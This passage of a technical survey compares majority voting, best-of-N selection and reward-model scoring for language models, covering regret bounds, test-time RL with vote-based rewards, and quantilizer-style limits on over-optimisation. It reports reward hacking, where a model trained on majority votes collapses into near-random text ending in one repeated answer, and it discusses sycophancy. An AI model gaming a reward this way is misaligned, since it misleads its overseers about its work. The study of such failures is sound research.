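For a single question, this seems to make errors permanent. In the running example, a large vote would return B, so training would reward B and not A. B would become more common, and later votes would favour it more strongly. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and reports that wrong majorities become much more frequent as questions get harder. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the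 reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, add that in general no one can detect a systematically wrong majority without outside information, because a confident wrong answer looks just like a confident right one. Their training method, which is more cautious when the vote is divided, matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 tests, but it does not protect against a confident wrong majority.

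Yet TTRL often works well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. The vote could not have improved so much if training only strengthened existing majorities.

Wilson and colleagues explain this by noting that each training step adds up the weight changes from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to one set of weights. In the batches they measured, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question. If wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The correct labels push in a shared direction, so their effect grows in proportion to the number of questions and eventually dominates. This is the same distinction between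 random and systematic error, applied across questions instead of across samples.

They tested the explanation by deliberately corrupting correct labels and measuring how well the resulting training direction agreed with the true one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, agreement stayed at about 1. With 20% flipped by a rule based on answer length, it fell to 0.29, and with 31% it turned negative. Majority votes behaved like random flips, with an agreement of 0.997. An ordinary reward model scored slightly but measurably worse, at 0.982, because it favours the same kinds of answer on every question.

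The policy also corrected some of its own wrong majority answers. In a set of 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, the untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 training steps, 13 of those were right, about three times as many as chance variation in the samples would produce. Any overlap between the 134 problems and the training questions was too small to matter. Over the whole benchmark, majority-vote accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes as the reward, but to 84.5% with an answer key.

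Longer training on majority answers can make accuracy collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority answers to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. On two of them, the best results matched those from training with true answers. On the third, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. It earned full reward this way because identical answers always match the majority.

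These results are compatible. Wilson and colleagues followed training for only 20 steps, during which the wrong votes stayed mostly unrelated. Giving one answer to every question is the opposite kind of error, since it pushes the policy the same way on all of them. Sycophancy is probably the same kind of error, because a habit of agreeing with the user would mislead the vote in the same direction on many questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise reports that wrong majorities can still improve reasoning, but that early success gives way to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when. *Co-rewarding* (2025) instead reports stable training when the reward comes from a different view of the data or from a model kept separate from the current policy.

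### Finding a scorer that fails differently

To correct a policy's most common mistake, a scorer needs to reject that mistake, but it can be wrong about other things, and its errors need not be statistically independent of the policy's. The practical question is which kinds of scorer are likely to reject it.

Running a program is one of the better options because the result of a calculation doesn't depend on the answer the policy favors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses this to correct the training loop. It gives answers that pass a check with tools more weight in the vote, so a minority answer can win. But if the policy misreads the question and then writes the program itself, running the program will confirm the answer to the wrong question. Formal proof has the same weakness when the policy also translates the question into formal language.

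Measurement provides evidence from outside any language model. When a chemist tests a proposed compound, shared training data can't distort the result. The measurement still has to be of the right thing. The thumbs-up button, for example, recorded real human reactions, but only immediate ones. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is closer to the goal and slower to measure.

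When only people can judge the answers, using different raters may help more than using a different model. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models with different architectures were biased towards agreement at similar rates, which suggests that architecture is not the main cause. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that who the raters are and what they are asked to judge can matter a lot. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question rates the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief behind the question. They did not test this, but a test would take little effort.

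Editing a biased scorer is less dependable. *One Bias After Another* describes an attempt to find and remove the direction in a reward model's activations that corresponds to agreement with the user. This cut the sycophancy rate of a Qwen-based reward model from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions, but raised the rate of a Llama-based one from 75.6% to 88.7% on another.

Developers can test any scorer on questions with known answers by comparing its ratings of the policy's most common wrong answers with its ratings of the right ones. Random wrong answers, or those from another model, would be a poor substitute because they could leave out the mistake that the scorer shares with the policy.

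## Voting and score-based selection compared directly

A developer who has drawn N answers to a question can choose the most common one or the one a reward model scores highest. Theorists compare the two methods on the same samples by bounding how far each method's answer can fall short of the best one available, given a scorer with a known average error. These bounds describe the worst case, so a method may do much better on a particular question.

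### Regret and the coverage coefficient

Regret is the expected true reward of an ideal policy minus the expected true reward of the method's answer. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and the ideal policy is always correct, a method that is right 70% of the time has a regret of 0.3.

The ideal policy may favour answers that the actual policy seldom writes. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient,

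C = Σ π*(y)² / π(y), summed over all answers y,

where π is the actual policy and π* the ideal one. If the ideal policy always gives the one correct answer, and the actual policy gives it with probability p, then C = 1/p. A question that the policy gets right one time in ten has C = 10, and the running example has C = 3.3. (This C is a number and has nothing to do with answer C in that example.)

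Coverage as measured in experiments (pass@N) rises towards 1 as N grows, and a high value is good. The coverage coefficient does not depend on N, is never below 1, and is better when low. If there is one correct answer, the two are linked by

coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/C)^N.

With C = 10, coverage is 65% after ten samples and 99.5% after fifty.

### A limit for every method

Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the policy's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every selection method has regret of at least ¼√(C·ε²) when C is at least 16. This bound does not depend on the number of samples N, so drawing more samples does not lower it.

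A reward model with a small average error can still be far wrong about one answer. If it misjudges an answer by Δ, and that answer makes up 1/C of the samples, this adds only Δ²/C to the mean squared error. A mean squared error of ε² therefore allows a misjudgement as large as √(C·ε²).

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains a proof that uses cases like this one. Answers X and Y each make up 10% of the samples, and the reward model gives both a score of 1. One is actually worth 1 and the other 0.968, so the reward model's mean squared error is about 0.0001. Because X and Y have the same frequency and score, neither counting nor scoring reveals which is better. A method that usually picks X will usually pick the worse answer when Y is better.

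### What best-of-N can guarantee

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret. Without constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

C/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term covers the risk that none of the N samples is good enough, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers over-optimisation. Best-of-N can return an answer only if one of the N samples gives it, so the probability that it returns a given answer is at most N times the probability that the policy generates that answer in a single sample. The mean squared error on the returned answers is therefore at most N·ε², and the average error is at most √N·ε.

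The table shows the bound for C = 10 and ε² = 0.0001.

| N | C/N | √(N·ε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is lowest at N = (2C/ε)^(2/3), or about 160. At 10,000 samples the bound no longer excludes any result, since regret cannot exceed 1. Regret can in fact be large at that point. For example, a reward model might give its top score to a worthless answer that the policy writes once in 10,000 samples on average, and score everything else correctly. Its mean squared error is then 0.0001, but best-of-10,000 returns the worthless answer 63% of the time.

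The bound's lowest value, 0.19, is about six times √(C·ε²), which is 0.03 here. Huang and colleagues show that part of this gap comes from best-of-N itself rather than from a loose bound. For every N, there is some case in which the regret of best-of-N is at least about ε^(2/3), although C is small and a better method could get close to ε. They attribute this to the fact that raising N to find better answers also increases the pressure on the score. They propose a more cautious selection rule that separates these two effects and reaches the limit of √(C·ε²).

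The gap between best-of-N and the limit nearly closes on questions with one correct answer. The chance that all N samples miss that answer is less than e^(−N/C), which can replace C/N in the bound. The new bound is lowest near N = 50, at about 0.08, and in general it matches the limit up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-N falls clearly short only when answers can have many levels of quality and the ideal policy strongly favours some very rare ones.

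These numbers assume an unusually accurate reward model, with a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the typical error is 0.2, the second term reaches 1 at N = 25. The bounds are therefore more useful for showing how regret changes with N than for choosing N.

### What voting cannot guarantee

Di and colleagues study majority voting that multiplies each answer's share of the samples by a weight that increases with the answer's reward. They prove that for any such weighting, there are questions on which regret stays above a constant no matter how many samples the developer draws, even when every reward is exactly right.

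Their construction relies on a mediocre answer that is common enough to beat the best one. Suppose the weight is the reward itself.

| Answer | True reward | Share of samples | Share × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Worthless | 0 | 50% | 0 |

A plain vote converges to the worthless answer, and a weighted vote converges to the mediocre one, which gives a regret of 0.5. The proof shows that the expected regret is at least 0.25 once there are about 125 samples. Best-of-N with the same exact rewards would return the best answer 99.5% of the time with 50 samples.

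In this case, a steeper weighting, such as the cube of the reward, makes the best answer win by 0.10 to 0.05. But the mediocre answer would win again if it were more than eight times as common as the best one, and every fixed weighting that gives the mediocre answer some weight has a similar threshold.

The construction works only if some answers deserve partial credit. If every answer is either right or wrong and wrong answers get zero weight, a vote weighted by exact rewards picks a right answer whenever at least one sample is correct. A plain vote can still pick a wrong answer in that case, as the running example shows.

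### Combining frequency with reward

Di and colleagues combine the two methods in a procedure called Best-of-Majority. It draws N samples, discards every answer that makes up less than a fraction α of them, and returns the highest-scoring remaining answer.

Discarding rare answers helps because a reward model with a small average error cannot be very wrong about common ones. An answer with probability q contributes q times its squared error to the average squared error, ε², so the error on that answer is at most √(ε²/q). With ε² = 0.0001, the error is at most about 0.03 on an answer that makes up 10% of samples, but the reward model can be completely wrong about an answer that appears once in 10,000.

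The proof sets α to 3/(4C), or 7.5% when C = 10. Regret is then at most about √(C·ε²), plus the reward model's error on the best answer, plus a term that vanishes as N grows. This bound matches the limit for any method, and increasing N does not weaken it. But it takes many samples to become useful. When C = 10, the vanishing term falls below 0.03 only after about 2,400 samples.

In the running example, the threshold is 22.5%, so only A and B pass it in a large sample. If the scorer overrates one of the rare wrong answers, best-of-100 nearly always fails, but the combined method removes that answer and returns A. The combined method still returns B if the scorer rates B, the policy's most frequent answer, above A. It also discards the correct answer if that answer is rarer than the threshold, so developers need some idea of how often the policy is right.

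Di and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. They drew 500 samples for each MATH-500 problem, grouped those with the same final answer, and gave each group the average score of its samples.

| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest average score (best-of-N) | 83.6% |
| The same, without answers below 0.3% of samples | 86.0% |
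| The same, without answers below 0.5% | 86.8% |
| The same, without answers below 1.5% | 87.4% |
| Majority vote | 86.4% |

With 500 samples, a threshold of 0.3% removes only the answers that appeared once. Removing them alone recovered 2.4 of the 3.8 points by which best-of-N trailed the best setting. One likely reason is that an answer seen once has a single, noisy score, while a common answer's score is averaged over many samples. The best combined result beat the vote by only five problems out of 500, so the experiment is stronger evidence against plain best-of-N than against voting.

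On the harder 2024 AIME, best-of-N tended to get worse as N grew from 100 to 2,000, and voting scored low throughout. The combined method did better than both from 200 samples on and declined little.

### Whether best-of-N is suboptimal

Whether best-of-N falls short of the limit depends on how one measures quality. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use different measures and reach the opposite conclusion. Block also worked on the paper by Huang and colleagues, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

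They replace expected reward with win rate, the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the policy, with ties counting as half a win. They also replace the mean squared error with a pairwise error, ε_pw, which is roughly how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two answers from the policy is better. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N in win rate is then at most

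N·ε_pw + E_N, where E_N = Σ max(π*(y) − N·π(y), 0), summed over all answers.

E_N is large when the ideal policy gives some answers far more than N times as often as the actual policy does. Any other method has cases where its regret is at least about the smallest value this sum can take. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

The conclusions differ because win rate depends only on rank. An answer from the policy's top 1% beats a random answer 99.5% of the time on average, and one from the top 0.1% beats it 99.95% of the time. Missing the best answers therefore lowers win rate by less than half a percentage point, even if they are worth twice as much as the others. The difficult cases that Huang and colleagues construct depend on rare answers with high rewards, which hardly affect win rate.

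Sriraman and Block argue that their measures are closer to practice, because doubling every score leaves best-of-N's choices unchanged but can greatly change the mean squared error. Developers also train most reward models on comparisons, so a true numerical reward may not exist. This reasoning fits a chatbot that people judge by comparing replies, but it fits poorly with a search for faster programs or more profitable plans, where the size of an improvement matters and an exceptional answer can be very valuable. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in expected reward.

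For answers that are either right or wrong, the two measures of quality agree. If the policy is right with probability p, a correct answer has a win rate of 1 − p/2 and a wrong one (1 − p)/2. These always differ by one half, so regret in win rate is half the regret in accuracy. In this case, both papers find that best-of-N with the right N is close to optimal.

The pairwise error is less suitable for such questions because it counts half an error whenever the reward model gives different scores to two equally good answers. In the running example, 58% of pairs are both right or both wrong. A reward model that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but never gives two samples the same score, would therefore have a pairwise error of 0.29. Best-of-N with this reward model would pick a correct answer whenever one was sampled, yet the bound would exceed 1 from N = 4.

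Neither paper disputes that too many samples can do harm, since both bounds grow with N. "Optimal" here means optimal with the right N, which varies between questions, and the theorems do not give developers a way to find it. Sriraman and Block note that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the more complicated rule, either by giving better answers or by needing fewer samples.

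### An experiment in which voting won

*Think Deep, Think Fast* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with best-of-N and several more elaborate methods, including having a model revise its answer repeatedly and combining several models' proposals into one. The tests used MATH-500, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, and GPQA Diamond. For voting, they drew 100 samples per question from models trained to reason at length and 256 from ordinary models. For best-of-N, the model that wrote the answers also graded each one three times on a scale from −100 to 100.

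Voting beat almost every other method with the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and most methods with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where repeated revision beat voting on all three sets of questions. The revision methods took so much compute that they were run only once, so their results are less certain.

The study did not test a separately trained reward model, and Wang and colleagues say that adding one could change the result. The study therefore shows only that voting beats one kind of scoring, a model's quick grading of its own work.

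### Experiments in which scoring won

Slower, more careful self-grading gave the opposite result. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) drew 200 answers per question from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and had the same model check each one up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with a proof, then looked for errors. If the leading candidates had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared each pair 100 times.

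| Questions | Single sample | Vote over 200 | Vote over 1,000 | Self-checking over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam (15) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 120 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 73 | 97 |

Self-checking led on all four sets, though each result comes from a single run and the AIME set has only 15 problems. It also used far more computation. A full run cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time, or $200 if a cheaper first round removed weak candidates. More votes would probably not have closed the gap, since 1,000 votes did no better than 200 overall, and 10,000 did no better than 50 on AIME.

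On one AIME problem, the correct answer, 601, appeared once in 200 samples, while the wrong answer 1 appeared 124 times, so a majority vote would have returned 1. The checks scored the solution ending in 601 at 98%, those ending in 1 at 36%, and the best-scoring wrong answer at 76%, so choosing the highest score would have returned 601. A vote weighted by these scores would still have favored 1 over 601 by about 45 to 1. Best-of-Majority would have discarded 601 at any frequency threshold above 0.5%.

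More samples also made the selection itself more accurate, the opposite of over-optimisation. Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that had at least one correct sample and that voting did not already solve. Self-checking chose correctly more often on these questions as the number of samples rose towards 200. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a clearly written correct solution, which is easier to verify.

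Scoring also beat voting when the scorer could look things up. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions from BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. One question asks for a video game from 1992 and gives clues about other games in its series. Finding the game takes many searches, but checking a suggested game takes only a few. The open model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 searches to answer a question and 18 to check an answer.

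With eight attempts per question, a vote among GLM-4.5's answers was right 35.7% of the time. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 raised accuracy to 40.8%, with about 560 more searches. When GLM-4.5 instead checked the original eight answers and the vote was weighted by the resulting scores, accuracy rose to 45% with only about 100 more searches. For K2, another open model, increasing the number of attempts to 32 raised the vote's accuracy from around 10% to 15.2%, with about 370 more searches. Checking eight attempts raised accuracy to 18% with 77 more searches, whether Zeng and colleagues chose the highest-scoring answer or weighted the vote by score.

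### Scorer quality and room for improvement

In two of these studies the model graded its own answers, yet voting won in one and scoring in the other. This may be because the grading differed in care. Wang and colleagues asked for three quick grades, while Zhao and colleagues used up to fifty detailed checks and direct comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also found that leading models of the time were poor judges when simply asked whether a solution was correct. On difficult cases left over from their experiments, GPT-4o recognised only 31% of wrong solutions as wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5%.

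Changes to the checking procedure give more direct evidence, because the policy stays the same. Self-checking solved 467 of the MATH problems with pairwise comparisons and 457 without them, while the vote solved 460. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker, self-checking solved 456, but the cost fell to about $12 per question and it still solved 7 AIME problems to the vote's 4.

The same scorer can do worse than voting on one benchmark and better on another because the room for improvement differs. On MATH, the vote was right on 460 problems, and 35 others had at least one correct sample. Scoring could therefore gain at most 35 problems, and it would lose more than that if it overturned 8% of the correct votes. On AIME, the vote was right on 4 problems and 7 others had a correct sample, so even a mediocre scorer could gain more than it lost. Scoring tends to be most useful on questions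 that voting handles badly, provided the samples contain correct answers and the scorer can recognise them.

Self-checking did not help on every hard set. On 44 olympiad questions within LiveBench Math, it solved 10 and the vote solved 11. The one-question difference means little, but Zhao and colleagues think the unusual format of these questions did not suit their checking procedure.

### Answers that cannot be counted

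Voting needs answers that match, so Wang and colleagues left it out of their tests on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, and long sequences of actions rarely match either. Developers can sometimes compare what programs do instead of their text, but for many open-ended tasks scoring is the only practical choice.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied scoring to Terminal-Bench V2, where an AI agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. A language model reads the full record of two attempts and rates each one. Ordinary judges of this kind gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons, so their scores could not be used to choose between them.

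To avoid ties, Kwok and colleagues average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of taking only the most likely one. If the model gives a 60% probability to a score of 14 and 40% to 15, the attempt receives 14.4. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, the successful attempt scored higher in 73.1% of pairs. A finer scale raised this share to 77.5%, and averaging over three separate criteria raised it to 78.3%.

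Selecting attempts this way solved 86.5% of the tasks. A perfect selector choosing from all the attempts on the benchmark's public leaderboard could have solved 98.9%. That pool may be larger than the one the scorer chose from, so imperfect scoring may account for only part of the difference.

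## Ways to limit how hard a score is pushed

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a compromise between drawing one answer from a policy and searching for the highest-scoring one. It ranks the policy's answers by score, keeps the top fraction q, and returns a random draw from that fraction. With q = 1 it returns an ordinary sample, and as q shrinks it comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring answer.

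### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer makes each answer in the top fraction 1/q times as likely as it is under the policy, and never returns the rest. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so for any kind of harm that is never negative,

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the policy.

This holds however bad the scorer is, and nobody needs to know in advance which answers are harmful.

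With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. If one in a million of the policy's answers contains dangerous advice, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's answers does, even if the scorer ranks all the dangerous ones first. That may still be too many, since a service that answers ten million questions a day could go from 10 dangerous answers a day to 1,000. If one in 200 of the policy's answers is dangerous, the bound is 50%, and at one in 100 or more it rules out nothing. The guarantee is therefore useful only against harms that the policy rarely causes. In the running example, the policy gives the wrong answer B 45% of the time, so any q below 0.45 allows the quantilizer to return B every time.

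Best-of-N also caps how much more likely an answer can become, but the cap is N times the answer's original probability, so it rises with the number of samples. If the highest-scoring 1 in 10,000 answers are all harmful, best-of-10,000 returns one of them 63% of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so 1% of the time.

The regularised best-of-N rule that Sriraman and Block propose amounts to a quantilizer with q = 1/M. It draws N samples and returns one at random from the top k, where k is N/M rounded up. Each sample has at most a 1/k chance of being returned, so no answer becomes more than N/k times as likely as under the original policy, and N/k is at most M. They derive the rule by penalising a new policy for any probability it gives an answer beyond M times what the original policy gives it.

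The developer has to choose M. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound on the rule's regret in win rate is the best-of-N bound with M in place of N, plus 1/N. No term grows with N, which Sriraman and Block describe as eliminating reward hacking. But quality can still fall as N grows, because the rule is identical to best-of-N until N exceeds M. For the scorer that ranks the rare wrong answer C first and the correct answer A second, the rule with M = 100 returns A 66% of the time at N = 6 and less than 1% at N = 100, and this rate does not recover with more samples. With M = 3 and a large N, the rule returns A 85% of the time.

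The bound also weakens if the developer compares the answers with those of a different model, as some public leaderboards do. The 1/N term then becomes √(M/N), so with M = 100, reducing it to 0.01 takes a million samples instead of a hundred. Sriraman and Block support the rule with proofs but no experiments. They expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice when no guarantee is needed for large N.

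### Weighting samples by their scores

Soft best-of-N draws N samples and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the sample's score. If three samples score 1, 2 and 4, their chances of being picked are 4%, 11% and 84% with λ = 1, and 14%, 23% and 63% with λ = 0.5. At λ = 0 every sample is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-N.

For a fixed λ, a large N normally brings the rule close to the policy that ideal training with a KL penalty would produce. Quality can fall as N grows if λ is too high for the scorer. Heavy-tailed scores are a worse problem because the largest e^(λr) in a big batch exceeds all the others combined, which turns the rule back into best-of-N. Replacing each score with its rank, scaled between 0 and 1, prevents this. No answer can then become much more than λ times as likely, unless λ is small.

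Khalaf and colleagues tested the rule on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy, except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the proxy rose. When this fault affected the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around N = 50. They built the fault themselves and chose λ with access to the true reward, so this result is close to the best case. In a second test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one. Where best-of-N's results rose and then fell, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ stayed at the peak. Where the small model's scores disagreed with the larger model's throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the small model's scores.

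Their own proposal, Best-of-Poisson, makes the number of samples random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. Averaging the best-of-N density N·u^(N−1) over the possible values of N gives the winner's rank the density

(μu + 1)e^(μ(u−1)).

For a given average rank, Best-of-Poisson stays within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible KL divergence. This is only a tiny improvement, because best-of-N is already close to the minimum. Best-of-3, for example, has a divergence of 0.43 nats, and the minimum is 0.41. A more practical benefit is that μ can take any value, while N must be a whole number. Best-of-Poisson is no safer for the highest-scoring answers, since it can make an answer μ + 1 times as likely, the same as best-of-N with that average number of samples. Quality can rise and then fall as μ grows, as it did in the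 experiment with the built-in fault.

The more cautious rule from Huang and colleagues, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises the chi-squared divergence. This is half the average of (ratio − 1)² over the policy's answers, where the ratio is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. Squaring makes it very costly to turn a rare answer into a common one. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's probability by

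max((r − t)/β, 0).

Answers that score below the threshold t get zero weight, and the weights of the others increase linearly with score instead of exponentially. The developer chooses β, and the procedure finds the t that makes the average weight 1.

Suppose five samples score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With β = 0.1 the threshold is 0.65, so only the last two remain, with chances of 30% and 70%. With β = 0.5 the threshold is 0.1, so all five remain, with chances from 4% to 36%. The procedure picks an answer by going through the samples in turn and accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. If it accepts none, it returns an ordinary sample.

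For any fixed β, the theory gives a lower bound on the rule's quality that holds however large N becomes. Huang and colleagues note that quality can still decline to that bound if it starts above it. The best β depends on the reward model's error and on how well the policy covers good answers, and developers usually know neither.

They compared the cautious rule with best-of-8,192 on answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, using four reward models on three sets of questions. With the weakest reward model on grade-school problems, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the policy, while the cautious rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model on the same problems, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious rule by 12.4%. The cautious rule did better in 8 of the 12 combinations, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison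 also favoured the cautious rule, because the researchers tuned β but left N at 8,192.

The running example gives a fairer comparison. Suppose again that the scorer ranks C first and A second. If each rule uses ranks as scores, draws as many samples as it needs, and has its best setting, the chances of returning A are as follows.

| Rule | Best setting | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 6 | 66% |
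| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 5.2 | 63% |
| Soft best-of-N | λ = 6.4 | 62% |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 0.08 | 75% |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.35 | 86% |

The quantilizer does best because it treats all answers in the top fraction alike, while the other rules favour the highest-ranked answers, which are C. A different kind of fault in the score could change how the rules compare. All five rules return C almost every time if the developer pushes the score hard enough. Finding the best settings also required knowing which answers were right.

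### Choosing when to stop

HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, gets that knowledge from a calibration set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and looks for the setting at which a little more selection would leave the average true reward unchanged. For best-of-N, this means solving

∫ Q(u)(1 + N ln u)u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1,

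where Q(u) is the average true reward at rank u. In the running example, the solution is 5.6, which rounds to the correct answer of 6. For soft best-of-N on ranks, the condition is that rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the answers the rule returns.

HedgeTune needs calibrating only once, so the true scores can come from a slow and expensive judge, although the tuning then also fits that judge's errors. The method assumes that quality has a single turning point, but that point can be a minimum, so a developer who solves the equation without checking the direction of change could select the worst N. A setting calibrated on a mixture of questions can also be wrong for most of them, for example if easy questions benefit from hundreds of samples and hard ones deteriorate after five.

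*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a rule that sets N separately for each question and needs no labels. As samples arrive, the rule fits two normal curves to their scores and treats the curve with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the curve with the lower mean is wider, wrong answers should eventually get the top scores. The rule then estimates the turning scale n* from the two curves and stops sampling at n*, or at 32 samples if n* is smaller.

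Assigning the curves this way fails when wrong answers score higher on average, which the paper found in 11.1% of cases. In 3.5%, the gap was at least a full point. If the wrong answers also have the wider spread, the rule never stops early and gives the same result as best-of-N. If they have the narrower spread, the rule may stop before accuracy recovers at large N.

When the two spreads are similar, n* can be far larger than the best N, so the rule may also continue long after accuracy has peaked. In tests with one reward model, stopping early gave better answers than best-of-N, with far fewer samples, on problems where accuracy rose and then fell. It did not improve accuracy on problems where more samples kept helping.

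*Whether or Where?* sets the cap using labelled answers near the top of the ranking. For each pair of task and reward model, it checks on half of the questions whether the top-scoring eighth of answers is correct less often than average. If so, it limits N to the value that worked best on that half. Otherwise, it keeps the full budget of 32. It then measures the result on the other half.

The caps raised accuracy over best-of-32 by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 pairs and 9.2 points on the six pairs with a faulty top. Soft best-of-N on ranks, which chooses less strictly among all 32 samples, did about as well, with gains of 0.7 and 9.2 points. Most of the gain on the six pairs probably came from three reward models that made answers worse from the first extra sample. The best cap for those is N = 1, which means not using the reward model at all. Capping requires labels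 for each task, policy and reward model.

### Doubting unfamiliar answers

The rules so far limit how much a high score can count, whatever the answer looks like. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu and colleagues instead reduce the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary samples from the policy. The network does this well for text like its training data and badly for other text, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

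adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error.

Best-of-N then uses the adjusted scores. Training the network requires prompts but no correct answers, and calculating the error takes about as much compute as running the reward model again. Yu and colleagues trained the network only on answers to grade-school problems from GSM8K, then tested it on three sets of questions. The table shows accuracy at N = 512.

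| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty recovered everything best-of-N had lost to over-optimisation and added a little more. On the other two sets, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than using the score. The improvement there came from not using a bad scorer, and a method that doesn't use the scorer can only favour answers the policy already tends to produce.

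Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. A format checker might have achieved some of the same improvement with less computation.

Larger versions of the network reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but selected worse answers, probably because they could also reproduce the features of unfamiliar text. Features from an untrained random network worked much less well, with a best accuracy of 74.9% at N = 512 on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues also prove, under strong assumptions, that the penalty beats best-of-N in a simplified setting where the true reward is a linear function of an answer's features.

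The penalty is designed for reward models that err mainly on unusual answers. It doesn't correct errors on common answers, such as B, the most familiar answer in the running example. It can also reject a correct solution because its method is unusual.

### Combining several scorers

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, or takes the lowest, so that one model's mistake has less effect. *Whether or Where?* cites evidence that ensembles reduce some forms of over-optimisation. As with votes, averaging helps less when the models' errors are correlated. In the earlier example of the winner's curse, best-of-100 reached an average quality of 1.77 with one reward model, compared with 2.51 with a perfect one. Averaging four reward models with independent errors raises the 1.77 to 2.24. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models reach only 1.97, and adding more cannot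 raise the average above 2.05. Taking the lowest score works well against a fault that only one model has, because a single low score can reject the answer. Neither approach helps when all the models overrate the same answer.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine scorers with weights learned from labelled examples. In the simplest version, they replace the policy's probability p(y) with a new one proportional to

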